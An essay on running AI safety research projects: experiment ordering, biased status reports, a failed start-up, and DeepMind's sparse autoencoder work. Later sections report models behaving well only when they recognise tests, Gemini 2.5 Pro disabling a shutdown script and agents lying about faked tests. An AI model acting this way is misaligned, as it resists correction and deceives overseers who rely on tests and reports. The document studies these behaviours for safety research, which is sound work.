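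Of any two steps, the one to do first is the one with the smaller ratio of time taken to chance of failure. That ratio is 4/0.1 = 40 for the dataset and 1/0.5 = 2 for the check, so the check comes first. Sorting by the same ratio gives the best order for any number of steps, according to a review of the mathematics by Ünlüyurt (2025), *Sequential testing problem*. Steinhardt thought that more than two steps would require comparing every possible order, which for ten steps is over 3.6 million. Sorting by the ratio works only if the steps succeed or fail independently. If they don't, finding the best order is computationally hard in general.

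Steinhardt's own shortcut is to sort steps by failure rate, −ln(p)/T, where T is the time a step takes and p is its probability of success. This assumes that a failure can come to light at any point during the step, not only at the end. The two methods sometimes give different orders. In one of his examples, a 30-minute task has a 90% chance of success and a four-hour task has a 40% chance. The short task should go first if failures appear only at the end, but the long task should go first, by a small margin, if they can appear along the way. He admits that all such probabilities are made up. The rule is most useful when the contrast is as large as that between 40 and 2.

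Researchers can often do better by splitting off a quick test from each step. Steinhardt calls this de-risking, and recommends de-risking every part of a project before carrying out any of them. For instance, someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before building the software to process the rest.

Perez recommends Steinhardt's essay to people doing alignment experiments, where such tests can take very little effort. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he suggests testing an idea first by sending a model 10 to 100 chat messages, then adding examples to the prompt, then sampling many answers and picking the best. He recommends training a model only after these steps, and leaving reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) until last because it takes the most time and the most complicated code. He thinks choosing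 experiments carefully in this way can yield at least ten times as much information in the same time.

### Reporting questions settled instead of tasks done

Measuring progress by uncertainty removed can give a very different result from measuring it by work completed. Suppose the two-step team builds its dataset first and succeeds. After four weeks it has done 80% of the planned work and is on schedule, but its chance of success has risen only from 45% to 50%. If it runs the one-week check first and that succeeds, it has done 20% of the work and its chance of success has doubled to 90%.

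The fictional probe team faced a similar choice in week eight. It could continue labelling or run a test proposed in its log to see whether the wording of its instructions explained the probe's low score on another group's data.

| How the team spends week eight | Report of tasks done | Report of questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | We labelled 1,200 more answers, trained a second labeller and drafted half of the guide to borderline cases. | None. Our chance of reaching 0.80 on the other group's data is still 30%. |
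| Testing the wording | We retrained the probe five times and saw no improvement. | Does our wording explain the low score? Probably not, since five new wordings all scored between 0.60 and 0.63. Our chance of reaching 0.80 is down from 30% to 15%. |

Labelling looks like the better week in the middle column, but the right-hand column shows that the team learned something only from the test, even though the result was bad news. Perez tells his collaborators that "every experiment is a win" if they learn from it, and a report in this form makes it easier for a supervisor to agree.

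A Stanford course on computer science research teaches students to plan each week around answering a question, which is close to what psychologists call a learning goal. *Velocity in Research*, Liu and Gillespie's slides for the course, adapted from earlier ones by Michael Bernstein, defines progress as how far the project has moved since the last meeting and velocity as how much the students have learned. A team that tried many ideas that all failed has made little progress but had high velocity, and the instructor would be thrilled with it. Students submit a short report giving this week's question, what is essential to answering it and what they can fake, the plan, the result, and next week's question and plan.

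The line about what they can fake is meant to prevent stalls. In one example from the slides, a team wants to know whether a model learns better from two video frames than from a single image, but two weeks later it is still downloading videos. The essential part is changing the model to accept two images, and the team could have started on that immediately using blank images.

A team can pad a list of questions with easy ones, just as it can pad a list of tasks. It helps to write down in advance what the team would do differently depending on each answer, because a question that wouldn't change the team's plans can probably wait. Lists of questions also suit some stages of research better than others. In *How I think about my research process*, Neel Nanda separates an exploration stage, where the aim is to gain information, from a later one where the aim is to convince yourself of a key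 hypothesis. Someone in the exploration stage may not know yet which questions to ask, so "I read 200 transcripts and noticed two things I can't explain" would be a good report for that week.

### One failed attempt rarely refutes an idea

The two-step calculation assumes that a failure is conclusive and ends the project, which is often untrue in deep learning. A commenter on Perez's post argued that Steinhardt's approach is hard to apply there because it may be impossible to show that an abstract idea is false, and because the failure of one version reveals little about the others. The commenter preferred Bernstein's advice to try many different approaches quickly.

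*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a model to reason, describes two experiments whose results depended heavily on the setup. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but consistently saw no meaningful improvement on a test of competition mathematics. It then tried models with 32 billion parameters or more and saw large gains. A team that could only afford the smaller models might have reported that the idea doesn't work. DeepSeek also compared two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with one setting at its usual default of 0.95, but nearly caught up when that setting was 1.0.

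DeepSeek also reported failing to improve its model through tree search, in which the model explores many branching lines of reasoning. It blamed this partly on the difficulty of training a second model to judge unfinished reasoning, but said the failure didn't rule out the approach. Eight months later, *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) built a different form of tree search into training, scoring each line of reasoning by checking its final answer. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, a record for its size, and used 5.7 times less computing time than training for longer.

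One failed attempt can be weak evidence against an idea. If an idea has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound idea works in any single attempt only 20% of the time, one failure lowers the chance that it is sound to roughly 44%, and five lower it to roughly 25%. Five failures should lower it less if they all share the same hidden flaw, such as a model that is too small.

Steinhardt anticipated much of this. He writes that someone whose experiment fails has often tested perhaps 0.1% of the ways of carrying out the idea, since an approach with three steps and ten ways of doing each can have a thousand combinations. He recommends finding out why an attempt failed and not abandoning an idea without a solid argument against it, and he doesn't count "I feel less motivated" as one. This is good advice, but the commenter argues that in deep learning the reason for a failure is often hard to find.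 DeepSeek saw its small models repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, but only learned that size was the obstacle when it tried larger ones.

A team can still report a question as settled if it words the finding narrowly. For example, "Reinforcement learning did not help our 7-billion-parameter model in this setup" will stay true, whereas the broader claim "reinforcement learning does not improve reasoning" would have been wrong within months. Readers can also see from the narrow wording what nobody has tried yet.

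It is harder to say when a team should give up on a question. Liu and Gillespie warn students against switching projects after one bad week, because nearly every project gets stuck at some point. Someone replying to the commenter on Perez's post took nearly the opposite view of language model research, saying that people who are stuck should usually move to another question because so many easy ones remain. For a safety team, the answer depends on why it chose the question. If it wants any useful result about deception, it can move on fairly quickly, but if a company is waiting to know whether probes are safe to rely on, an easier question is no substitute.

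## Why project status reports hide bad news

The person who decides whether to continue a project often hasn't worked on it and relies on a status report. Most research on how these reports go wrong comes from software projects, where the status is often a colour. Green usually means the project is on course, yellow that it needs attention, and red that it is in serious trouble.

### How often managers shade their reports

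Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, surveyed 56 project managers. Their work suggests that managers slant 60% of their reports on high-risk projects, and that they make things look too good about twice as often as too bad. By that estimate, 40% of reports are too optimistic, 20% are too pessimistic and 40% are unbiased.

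The 60% estimate rests on a simulation model, the opinions of a few risk experts and the managers' own answers, as Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*. They add that the true frequency is unknown. Managers may also be reluctant to admit to shading their reports, or may not notice themselves doing it. People still often quote the 60% as if somebody had checked real reports against real projects.

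### How a project in trouble reaches the top as green

A status report can be wrong because the manager misjudges the state of the project, slants the report, or both. Snow and Keil call the misjudgment error and the slant bias in *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2002). In their model, error and bias together can make the reported status very different from the true one, and the size of the difference depends heavily on the bias.

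The report then goes up through the organisation. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, says a written report gets greener as it passes through more political filters, and calls this "green shifting". This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but simple arithmetic shows how much a little softening at each level can distort a report.

Suppose a project's true status is red. The lead, judging honestly, has a 60% chance of seeing that it is red, a 30% chance of thinking it is yellow and a 10% chance of thinking it is green. The lead writes a report for a manager, who passes it on to the head of the division, who tells the board. The lead, the manager and the division head each have a 40% chance of softening the news by one colour, which is Snow, Keil and Wallace's estimate of the share of reports that are rosy.

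| Stage | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the lead honestly believes | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| What the lead writes | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| What the manager passes on | 22% | 40% | 39% |
| What the board hears | 13% | 32% | 55% |

Nobody in this chain changed the news by more than one colour, yet the board is more likely than not to hear that a failing project is on course. The example leaves out people who make the news sound worse. If each person also had a 20% chance of making it one colour worse, the board would be told the project is green 39% of the time, still about four times as often as the lead believed it was.

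The board can now infer very little from a green report. Suppose one project in five is in trouble and the board receives green reports for 90% of the sound ones. A green report then lowers the chance that a project is in trouble from 20% to only 13%. If the report had given the lead's honest opinion unaltered, green would have lowered the chance to 3%.

### Misreporting without an outright lie

Keil and colleagues spent ten months studying nine software projects in the government of one US state and interviewed 95 people about them. A state oversight board rated every large project each month and could cut off its funding. When the researchers chose the nine projects, the board rated eight green and one yellow. The researchers found misreporting on all but one of the projects.

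Much of the misleading reporting was technically true. A supervisor on one project knew that staff could not complete their training by the deadline. He included figures showing this in the monthly reports but did not mark them as a risk, and the auditors missed the problem. Another team removed functions from its software to meet its promised release dates and did not mention the cuts. A third declared its project complete after moving about $150,000 of unfinished work into later "phases", each too small for the board to oversee.

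A research team can easily do the same. The hypothetical probe team could have reported a "working probe" at the end of week six because the probe scored 0.99 on the team's own data, even though everyone had understood that milestone to require testing on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

The most troubled of the nine projects was a statewide system for police, fire and rescue services. After five years and more than $25 million, it was running as a pilot in three counties. A member of the oversight board recalled that its managers always needed one more month to finish an analysis, fix a problem or sign a contract. The probe team similarly kept saying that its activations would be ready in a day or two.

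The board's auditors responded by asking more questions, often in public meetings. Managers felt humiliated and began to answer only the literal question. One manager, asked whether he had a schedule for the next counties, said no, because his team had settled the order but not the dates. The auditors took such answers as signs of incompetence or deceit and asked even more questions. Keil and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing cycle of distrust.

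The interviews make the cycle believable, but they can't show that auditing made reports less honest overall, because the state audited all nine projects, leaving none for comparison. The oversight board also sponsored the study, which might have made some managers more guarded and others keen to complain.

### Why people keep quiet

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) tested a model of it that draws on whistle-blowing research. In this model, people first decide whether somebody ought to report the problem, then whether it is their own responsibility, and then whether they are willing to do it. The experiment varied how much harm the project's failure would cause and how much wrongdoing was involved. The model accounted for 24% of the variation in people's willingness to report.

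Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, used the same three steps to study blame and deadlines. He asked 159 students to imagine that they had just found serious defects in a software project and could lose their jobs if the delay turned out to be their fault. For half the students, the defects were in a part that an outside company had built, and for the other half, in their own part. The software was due in either one month or twelve.

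Students were more willing to tell the boss when they could blame the outside company. A short deadline had no direct effect on their willingness, but it made them more likely to think that the problem should be reported and that it was their job to report it. Adding the direct and indirect effects in Park's results gives modest totals. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived blame went with a rise of about 0.26 standard deviations in willingness to report, and the figure for the deadline was about 0.12.

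On average, the students leaned towards reporting, scoring 5.3 out of 7 for their willingness to tell the boss immediately. Park acknowledges that they might not do so in a real job. People with rent to pay and a boss they know might well be less willing.

The three-step explanation has not fully held up either. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the 2001 experiment almost exactly. As in the original, people who thought the problem ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, though only inside the organisation. But those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command, which reverses the original result. Petter and colleagues suggest that corporate scandals and new laws since the first study may have changed how people respond.

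Surveys of working managers avoid relying on students playing a role, though they still rely on self-reports. In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) reviewed 14 studies by members of their team. In one survey of 561 project managers, respondents distorted their reports more if the executive they reported to was more powerful, and less if they trusted that executive. In another study, managers were less willing to be truthful about a project that a senior person had invented and repeatedly championed.

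This last finding should worry AI safety teams, because the person who supervises a project is often the one who thought of it. A new researcher who tells a well-known supervisor that the idea isn't working is criticising the supervisor's judgement and risking a future recommendation.

### When the bad news arrives and nothing changes

Sometimes people do speak up and their managers ignore them. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* describes how HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, failed badly at its launch on 1 October 2013. Outside consultants had given a clear warning in late March, and senior White House officials reportedly heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track.

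The same team asked 60 students to judge a negative report and gave them information about its writer. The students treated the news as less relevant when the writer was less credible. A follow-up study found that people also tend to ignore bad news from someone who, unlike an auditor, has no official role in raising problems. But even auditors told the researchers that executives played down audit findings. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* suggests that this reluctance to listen may explain why some failing projects go on for so long.

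Another explanation is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a course of action because it is going badly. In Barry Staw's original experiment, published in 1976, business students played an executive dividing research money between two divisions of a company. When a division did badly, students gave it more money if they had made the earlier choice to fund it than if someone else had. Feeling responsible for the failure apparently made them want to prove their first decision right.

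Park uses this result to explain why people at lower levels stay silent. Someone responsible for a defect would rather spend another week trying to fix it than report it, and that unreported week of work is itself a small escalation. The project can then continue because the executive keeps paying for it and the engineer doesn't say it should stop.

Escalation seems to be common in software projects. Around 2000, researchers estimated that it happened in 30% to 40% of them, with cost and time overruns averaging more than 150%. Auditors judged that fewer than a quarter of the escalated projects had succeeded.

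But continuing with a troubled project is sometimes reasonable. Managers of the statewide emergency system said they had found no suitable alternative, and without an upgrade the state was unlikely to meet some federal requirements. The decision should depend on whether the remaining work is worth the time and money it still needs. In week eight, the probe team should have compared four more weeks of labelling with four weeks spent on something else, without treating the eight weeks already spent as a reason to continue.

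### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Outside review is the obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the state government study, scrutiny seemed to make managers more evasive. But Anandasivam and Premm (2009), in *Biased project status reports*, surveyed 91 professionals working on government systems and found that they were more likely to bias their reports on projects that were large, important or lacked controls. Clear rules may make people more honest, while hostile questioning makes them evasive. This is only a guess, because neither study assigned controls to projects at random.

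The one state project without misreporting gives the guess a little support. Its managers were angry at first that the auditors insisted on attending their monthly meetings, but the two sides then spent time agreeing on what the reports should contain. The researchers found no sign of misreporting afterwards. This is only one case, but other teams could easily agree with a reviewer on what "on course" means.

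People in Park's experiment spoke up more readily when the fault lay elsewhere, which gives some indirect support for having someone other than the person being judged report on the work. Few research teams have an outside company to blame, but a team can ask someone who didn't run the experiments to write the status report. That person knows less about the work, though, and has to rely on those who did it. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* recommends a milder version, in which project managers also report to an office whose head mentors them, but it does not describe a test of this.

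It also recommends that executives ask people at several levels instead of relying on one report. This too is only advice, but the arithmetic in the earlier example supports it. A board that read the lead's own report would see a green status 22% of the time instead of 55%, and one that got an honest answer from the lead in private would be told the status was green 10% of the time.

Park, Im and Keil suggest in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (2008) that managers may hear more bad news if they stress how little time is left to fix defects. Their evidence is a small, indirect effect among the students they studied. A supervisor who created false urgency to get more honest reports would probably lose the team's trust, which matters more.

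Dr. Dobb's recommends replacing written reports with short open meetings that senior managers can attend. The Maryland research group liked its version of these meetings, but nobody there could have cut off a student's funding in front of an audience. In the state government, managers described answering hostile questions in front of as many as 50 people, and one said this made staff start hiding things. Whether openness helps probably depends on how much power the audience has over the speaker.

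None of these studies tests criteria fixed in advance, such as a rule that a project turns red if it misses a certain result by a certain week. Such a rule should give the report's author less room to make the status look better than it is, and make it harder for the person who started the project to keep moving the goal. The rule still has to specify the right result, since the state team that removed functions from its releases met every date in its plan. If the probe team's rule had been "red if the probe scores below 0.65 on the other group's dataset by week eight," it would have been much harder to avoid red by pointing to a finished dataset.

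### A safety start-up that found out late

Coordinal Research, a start-up founded by people from the AI safety field, tried to build a platform that would run safety experiments automatically. A researcher would describe an experiment in a sentence or two, and AI agents would write the code, run it and return a report. The company raised $125,000 in 2025, and its remaining founder began winding it down in early 2026.

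According to the founder, the decisive moment in the project's failure came in mid-February 2026, when a friend tried the platform and couldn't work out how to use it. By then the founder had worked on the project for more than a year, with two successive cofounders for part of that time. The demonstration showed that the product was much further from ready than the founder had thought.

A potential funder had seen signs of the problem much earlier, in the first half of 2025. The funder saw some promise in a demonstration but advised making the interface much better. The founder responded by building an entire web application, with accounts, servers and monitoring screens. The founder rarely thought any of it was good enough to show, and so had few chances to find out that people still couldn't use it.

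Coordinal's best evidence of progress also came late. Over about a month in early 2026, the founder spent roughly $30,000 on computing and raised the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624. The founder now thinks that work should have come six to ten months earlier, because it gave fast feedback and a number that outsiders could understand. Meanwhile, new products from the large AI companies were replacing parts of what the company had built. In April, a grant-maker declined a proposed $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

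The main problem in this case was that the bad news hadn't been found yet. Nobody seems to have hidden it from a superior, and the founder was the superior. An honest status report in December 2025 might have been green or yellow, since a lot of software existed and worked when its author used it. This is one person's view, and failures look more predictable in hindsight, but the February test could have been run earlier because it needed only a friend and an afternoon.

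There was also pressure to slant reports to funders. The founder had refused to estimate how much the platform would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, believing that any such number would be meaningless. The founder now thinks that making one up would probably have helped with funders. Some people who declined to invent numbers no longer send reports to funders, so the remaining reports may overrepresent people who were willing to invent them.

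### What changes when the project is research

Software managers already find it hard to compare a project's actual state with the planned one. In research the plan itself may also be wrong, so honest error probably accounts for more of the misreporting. Suppose the lead of a failing research project has a 20% chance of recognizing that it is red, a 40% chance of thinking it is yellow and a 40% chance of thinking it is green. With the same softening at three levels as before, the board hears green 78% of the time. If everyone in the chain were completely candid, the board would still hear green 40% of the time.

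Trust and anonymity can't fix that second number. The lead needs better evidence, such as a test on somebody else's data, a prediction written down beforehand, or feedback from a friend who has tried the product. Coordinal's founder and the probe team both needed this kind of evidence more than they needed courage.

Small safety teams have an advantage because fewer people stand between the work and the person paying for it. In the original example, a lead who reported directly to the board would have given it a green report 22% of the time, without the two further rounds of softening. Failure is also more respectable in research than in software. A research team can get credit for publishing a negative result, as DeepMind's interpretability team did, but a state agency gets none for documenting its failure to deliver a police database.

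On the other hand, researchers often choose their own questions and build their reputations on particular ideas. Based on Staw's result, they should find it harder to give up on a question than someone who was assigned it. Their projects also run for a long time with no customer to complain, so continuing to invest in a failing project can look like patience.

A single colour is a poor way to report on such work because it combines whether the tasks are on schedule with whether the project is likely to answer its question. A lead could give each its own colour. During the probe team's weeks of labelling, the schedule would have been green and the chance of an answer yellow at best.

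## How DeepMind's interpretability team judged its work on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for making a model's activations readable. The team's main measure of progress kept improving, but the team later concluded that in the first six months it had learned little about whether the technique was useful.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

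At each layer, a language model turns every word it reads into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and a single number rarely matches a single concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list using a much larger dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is a direction in the space of activations. A large SAE may have 131,000 latents, but only a few are active for any one word. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one concept, such as a question mark or a request for help with a crime, so that they could see which concepts a model was using.

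If x is the list of activations, a basic SAE calculates

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The entries of f are the strengths of the latents, the columns of D are their directions, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x. The SAE learns W, D, b and c in training.

Researchers can score an SAE on sparsity and reconstruction with little effort. Sparsity is the average number of latents active at once, and fewer is better because a person can read a short list. To measure reconstruction error, researchers put x̂ into the model in place of x and check how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Using more latents makes it easier to rebuild x, so a fair comparison between SAEs holds sparsity fixed. The DeepMind team reduced reconstruction error at a given sparsity during 2024.

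Nobody expected a perfect score, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for any particular purpose. The error is averaged over ordinary text, which contains very little deception, so a new SAE design that cuts it by a third could be better at punctuation and no better at showing that a model is lying.

### The first progress update

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) popular in October 2023. DeepMind's team started working on them because a readable version of any activation would have made many other problems easier.

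In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its first progress update. Its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. In one experiment, the team tested Anthropic's proposed fix for latents that never activate. The fix did worse than an existing one, but the team found a change that made it competitive. The team also announced a forthcoming SAE design with a moderately better trade-off between error and sparsity.

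The team could meet both of its goals whether or not SAEs were useful, so counting missed goals that spring would not have revealed a problem. The team came closer to testing their usefulness when it tried to build steering vectors out of SAE latents. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors built from latents sometimes worked better than the originals, but in other cases the team struggled.

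### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described a different kind of test in the team's second progress update. They reasoned that if SAEs could eventually help with a goal as ambitious as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and on which SAEs had a good chance of outperforming other methods.

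The team chose the task of detecting prompts in which the user wants to do harm. They compared a baseline linear probe on all of the model's activations with probes that could use only one or a handful of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. They expected the SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn quirks of its training data.

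The team used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. It hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. It also put harmful text into innocent requests, such as asking how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and innocent requests with harmful text that were not in the training set.

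| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| Probe on one SAE latent | Too weak to fit the training data | Worse than the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
| Probe on about 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

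The team had predicted the opposite result. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The bottom row shows how an average error can mislead. On held-out prompts of a familiar kind, replacing the real activations with the SAE's version barely reduced the probe's performance. On unfamiliar prompts the drop was about 27 times as large, so the SAE must have been discarding information that mattered for those prompts.

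The test was not entirely fair to SAEs, because the linear probe scored 0.999 and left them almost no room to do better. The team had also used SAEs to clean the linear probe's training data. One latent that separated the two classes very well responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Without that discovery, the linear probe would probably have learned to rely on question marks too, although other researchers have used simpler methods to find similar flaws.

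A commenter objected that the team began with a human definition of harmful intent, which a probe trained on labelled examples is almost certain to fit better than an SAE. The model might use a slightly different concept, which an SAE could have found. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it is about to refuse.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why the SAEs had done worse. Harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, or these SAEs may have learned the concepts badly, and better SAEs would fix only the second problem. They called the result disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction on its own. They gave more weight to the overall pattern, which included other groups' poor results using SAEs for probing, for steering and for making models forget things. If SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, it shouldn't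 be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. The team stopped giving priority to SAE research but kept SAEs as a tool.

That seems a sound way to decide to give up on a line of work, because failures by several groups on different tasks are unlikely to share the same hidden flaw.

### The team's verdict on its own tracking

The team explained its wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. It wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" with SAEs and would have moved much faster by measuring its progress with proxy tasks. It felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about the main question, whether SAEs could make any activation readable. By the end of those months, at about the time of the first progress update, the team had shown that SAEs still worked on larger models, and it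 had better scores, but it didn't know what the scores meant.

This judgement was made in hindsight and cannot be tested. The early work also had a purpose, because if the team had tested crude SAEs in January 2024 and they had failed, many people would have said to wait for better ones. But even a failed test gives later designs a result to improve on. For example, another group's unlearning experiment, in which SAEs did badly, later became part of a standard set of SAE benchmarks.

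The project had partly stalled, though nobody hid this and no milestone would have revealed it.

### North Stars, proxy tasks and time boxes

The team now starts a focused project by choosing a North Star, a goal that, if met, would help the arrival of highly capable AI go well. The North Star usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so the team tracks progress with a proxy task on today's models.

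Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour gave a rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test" from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star is to stop models acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in one current model. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

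Google DeepMind recommends checking a proxy task by imagining that you have succeeded at it and asking whether you would then believe you had made progress on the North Star. If not, you need a different task. Reconstruction error fails this test because the team could not connect a lower error to anything it wanted SAEs to do. The hypothetical probe team, whose North Star is detecting deception in future models, could have applied the same test to its own measures.

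| Possible measure | Would success be progress towards detecting deception in future models? |
|---|---|
| Number of labelled answers | No. The team could label 9,000 answers and still have no working probe. |
| Score on held-back answers from its own dataset | Hardly. The probe already scores 0.99 there and only 0.61 on another group's data. |
| Score on the other group's dataset | Yes, to a degree. The probe would have to recognise deception that the team hadn't collected itself. |
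| Share of lies caught when AI agents deny having faked a software test, with 1% false alarms | Yes, more so, provided the team can establish that the agents really are lying. |

The last row is close to a proxy task that Google DeepMind itself suggests, though it warns that there are good reasons to distrust the task. The team thinks it would be reasonable not to study lie detection until somebody finds better examples of natural deception.

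The team recommends setting a fixed period for projects that start from curiosity, without a proxy task. During this time, researchers can follow whatever seems interesting, but every few days they should ask what the big idea is and whether they are stuck on an unproductive tangent. When the time is up, they should look for a proxy task that would confirm what they have found, ideally with help from somebody outside the project. The task can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to the prompt will stop a certain behaviour. If they can't find one, they can extend the time once and should then move on. The team aims for two weeks but says the right length depends on how long experiments take.

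If the probe team had treated its labelling as exploration, it would have had to justify the work at the end of week eight and stop by the end of week ten, two weeks earlier than it did.

The team often recommends a middle way to less experienced researchers, which is to pick a tentative proxy task, explore for a few days and then decide whether to change it. It did this itself with a large set of transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 Pro model. The team found the work much more productive once it had a North Star in mind, even a provisional one.

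The final rule is to try simple methods first. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to accept being shut down. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They stopped there and did not use any tools for studying the model's internals. The explanation may not hold for every model, as another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.

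For the probe team, the simple method would be to prompt a second language model to flag answers that look deceptive. If this method scored 0.85 on the other group's data, the team would need a good reason to continue with a probe that scored 0.61.

### Whether proxy tasks discourage deep discoveries

A commenter on the post, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objected that reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

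David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, made a similar case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), using the history of glassmaking. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers were turning fine glass into spectacles, which Bau compared to pragmatic interpretability. In 1609 Galileo used Venetian glass to build a telescope that showed ships fifty miles away, and the senate doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, though he had no practical reason to, and found moons around Jupiter.

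A commenter replied that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long been thinking about whether the Earth goes round the Sun and hoped the telescope might help. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story fits the DeepMind team's advice fairly well, since Galileo had an important question and an instrument that gave him evidence the same night. Darwin's story is harder to fit to the advice, because he worked on evolution for about twenty years before publishing.

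Famous successes are weak evidence because people forget the scientists who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing. Comparing scientists who had more freedom with those who had less would give better evidence.

Lindsey, whose team the DeepMind researchers admire, offers a stronger counterexample. He finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. One project he supervised began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. That gave them their first concrete tasks, such as using the direction to make the model harder to jailbreak. A limit of two weeks plus one extension might have ended the project too early.

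Google DeepMind accepts that this project might have produced nothing useful if it had started with proxy tasks. It says exploration is more likely to find something when Lindsey's team does it, because the team has excellent judgement and early access to new models that nobody else has examined. It thinks most researchers lack these advantages. That is plausible, but few researchers can tell in advance whether their own judgement is good enough for this kind of exploration.

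The team also accepts much of the general objection. It agrees that some of the field should do undirected basic science, though its members disagree about how much. It claims only that researchers already do more of this work than is justified, because they enjoy it. It also says that a time box can serve as a check-in, after which people may continue if they decide to. Rohin Shah, a colleague at DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the great majority of progress in the world comes from modest steps.

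Their underlying disagreement is over whether modest steps can make AI much safer without a deep theory of intelligence. The SAE case doesn't settle that, but it shows that ambitious work can go wrong because of weak feedback as well as impatience.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI who wants to understand neural networks completely, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that such ambitious work has good feedback of its own. One of his measures is whether a proposed circuit (the part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour) still works after researchers replace everything outside it with average values. In 2022, the best-known circuit for a simple language task used more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and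 neurons. The group trained its models specially to be simple, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement.

Gao expects people to find flaws in such measures and replace them, as in any healthy field. The strictest ones currently give every existing method a score of zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. This is a reasonable defence of internal measures, and a circuit test at least checks an explanation, unlike reconstruction error. But DeepMind's team could have defended its own score in much the same way in 2024. It would still help to ask every few months whether the simpler circuits let anyone do something they couldn't do before.

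### When the proxy task becomes the target

Proxy tasks are as open to Goodhart's law as any other measure. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss models that lie without them. The team's remedy is to regularly test its proxies on different data, ask what they would miss, and replace any that no longer track the North Star.

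This is good advice, but it depends on somebody noticing when a proxy stops working, and the team had to learn from experience that reconstruction error was a poor guide. A team could make the check more reliable by running a second test once a month and not trying to improve its score on that test. If the main score rises for two months and the second doesn't, the proxy has probably stopped working.

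Sometimes researchers shouldn't aim at the headline number. Lindsey's team needed to choose a steering vector by how well it suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of testing, and only then look at the rate of misbehaviour. If they had tried many vectors and kept the one that made the model misbehave most, they would have learned little about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, since a vector can cause misbehaviour directly.

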